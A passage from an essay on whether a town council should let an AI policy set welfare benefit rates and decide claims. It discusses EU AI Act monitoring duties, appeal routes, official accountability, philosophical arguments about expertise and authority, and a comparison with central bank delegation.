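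The AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, public bodies must monitor these systems in use. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the supervisor. Providers must also have a monitoring plan. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission's guidance on these plans is due by 2 September 2027, and that several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities that will supervise AI systems.

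Appeals work differently for claims and for rates. If the town refuses a resident's claim, the resident can show a caseworker the missing payslip, and the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions about them. A resident who thinks the rate is too low has no individual mistake to point to and needs a way to challenge the rate for everyone, such as a petition that forces a council vote or a court that can review the decision. Both depend on someone giving reasons, and the network can't, so the council has to give its own. Successful individual appeals should also lead to a review of similar cases, since tribunals ruled against Robodebt's method many times while the scheme kept running.

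All of this needs a named person who is responsible for the policy, perhaps the town's head of finance. To do more than take the blame when something goes wrong, this official should be able to see every proposal and every decision by the gatekeeper, and to suspend the policy without asking the vendor or waiting for the next council meeting.

### Whether a proof gives a right to govern

Even if the town could prove that its policy was close to the best possible, a resident who lost money under it could still ask why the policy should make the decision. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has authority because they know better. A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to impose it.

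Some philosophers give expertise more weight. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by using their own judgment. A proof of better outcomes would count for a lot on this view. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and how to share a town's money may be one of them.

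The proof also assumes a rule for combining residents' welfare, and residents disagree about which rule to use. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the average rule and the worst-off rule lead to different rates. A policy can be proved best under either rule, but the proof doesn't give the person who loses a reason to accept that rule. The choice of rule, the welfare floor and the weight given to future years are political decisions, so elected councillors should vote on them in public.

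A council could still delegate the benefit rate to an AI policy, much as many legislatures let a central bank set interest rates, which affect everyone. The bank's authority comes from a law that gives it a goal and that the legislature can change, so the bank doesn't lose its authority when a forecast turns out wrong. The council could likewise publish a goal, set a fixed term and vote on renewal. But legislators can question central bankers and decide not to reappoint them, while the AI policy's named official would have to answer for choices that nobody can fully explain. The next council must also be able to change the gatekeeper's rules by an ordinary public vote, or today's councillors would bind voters who never chose them.

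The case for fully delegating the yearly rate seems weak. If the low and middle rates both pass the gatekeeper, the remaining choice is largely about how much Cara should pay to help Ann. The council's yearly vote takes one evening, so automating it would save very little time, and councillors can still use the AI system's forecasts. Councillors might do worse than the policy would, for instance by choosing a popular rate just before an election. But the council can't vote on each of 500 benefit claims a day, so for those it would have to approve a rule, check a sample of the results and make sure people can appeal.
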